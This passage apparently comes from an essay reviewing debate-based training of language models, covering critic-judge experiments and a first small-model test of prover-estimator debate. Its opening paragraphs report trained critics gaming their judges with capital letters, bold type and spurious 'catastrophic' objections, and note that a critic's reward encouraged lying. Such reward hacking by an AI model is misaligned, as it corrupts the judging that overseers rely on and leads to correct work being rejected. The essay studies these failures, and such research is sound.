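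The critic also tried to manipulate the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Kenton for a wider audience, reports that the critic pointed out real mistakes but also used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for "catastrophic" flaws. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The published results depend on limiting the critic to 150 words, which may also keep it from explaining a subtle error.

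The critic's reward explains this behaviour. In some runs, the instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but a critic that did so would receive nothing if all eight verdicts agreed with it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, since they compare it to a defence lawyer and discard its output after training. People who use the trained model see only the solver's first answer. The debate may have made that answer more reliable, but the answer comes with no probability to help them judge it.

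A research update by Wells and colleagues from July 2026 shows that a model's answers can improve while the judging gets worse. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the experiment also had a model solve mathematics problems and face a critic before a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the model, which solved most of them before training. The two experiments also used different models and rules, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

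None of these critics had to state a probability. A critic rewarded for forecasting the verdict accurately would have less reason to attack a solution that the judge was certain to accept. But if it could sway the judge, it would gain by making the verdict more predictable, and critics might again use capital letters to do so.

### A first test with small models

Prover-estimator debate does ask for probabilities. Guan and Hou (2026) describe their experiment in *When Debate Fails* as the first full test of this method with trained language models. They used multiple-choice questions about long texts and started with two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, one as prover and one as estimator. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator with the Brier score on claims that these larger models had labelled true or false. They updated the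 prover once for every five estimator updates, because the theory assumes that the estimator has adapted to the prover's current strategy.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and its Brier score also fluctuated without lasting improvement. The prover's reward stayed mostly below zero, and it behaved much like the original model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a published example from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, although it could read the text.

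Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the incentives in the theory don't translate into something models can learn, and that the failure is not just a matter of scale. They acknowledge that their models were small, their debates shallow and their labels unreliable. Their prover also couldn't write relevant subclaims, so the experiment didn't really test the incentives. They write in their summary that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with how little the prover changed. They did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem that the protocol was meant to solve.

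A better test would need models that can already break a question into sensible parts, and perhaps another source of probabilities. Guan and Hou's estimator wrote its probabilities as text and sometimes failed to give a valid number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest taking probabilities from repeated samples or from token probabilities. In the experiments on single answers, both methods usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.
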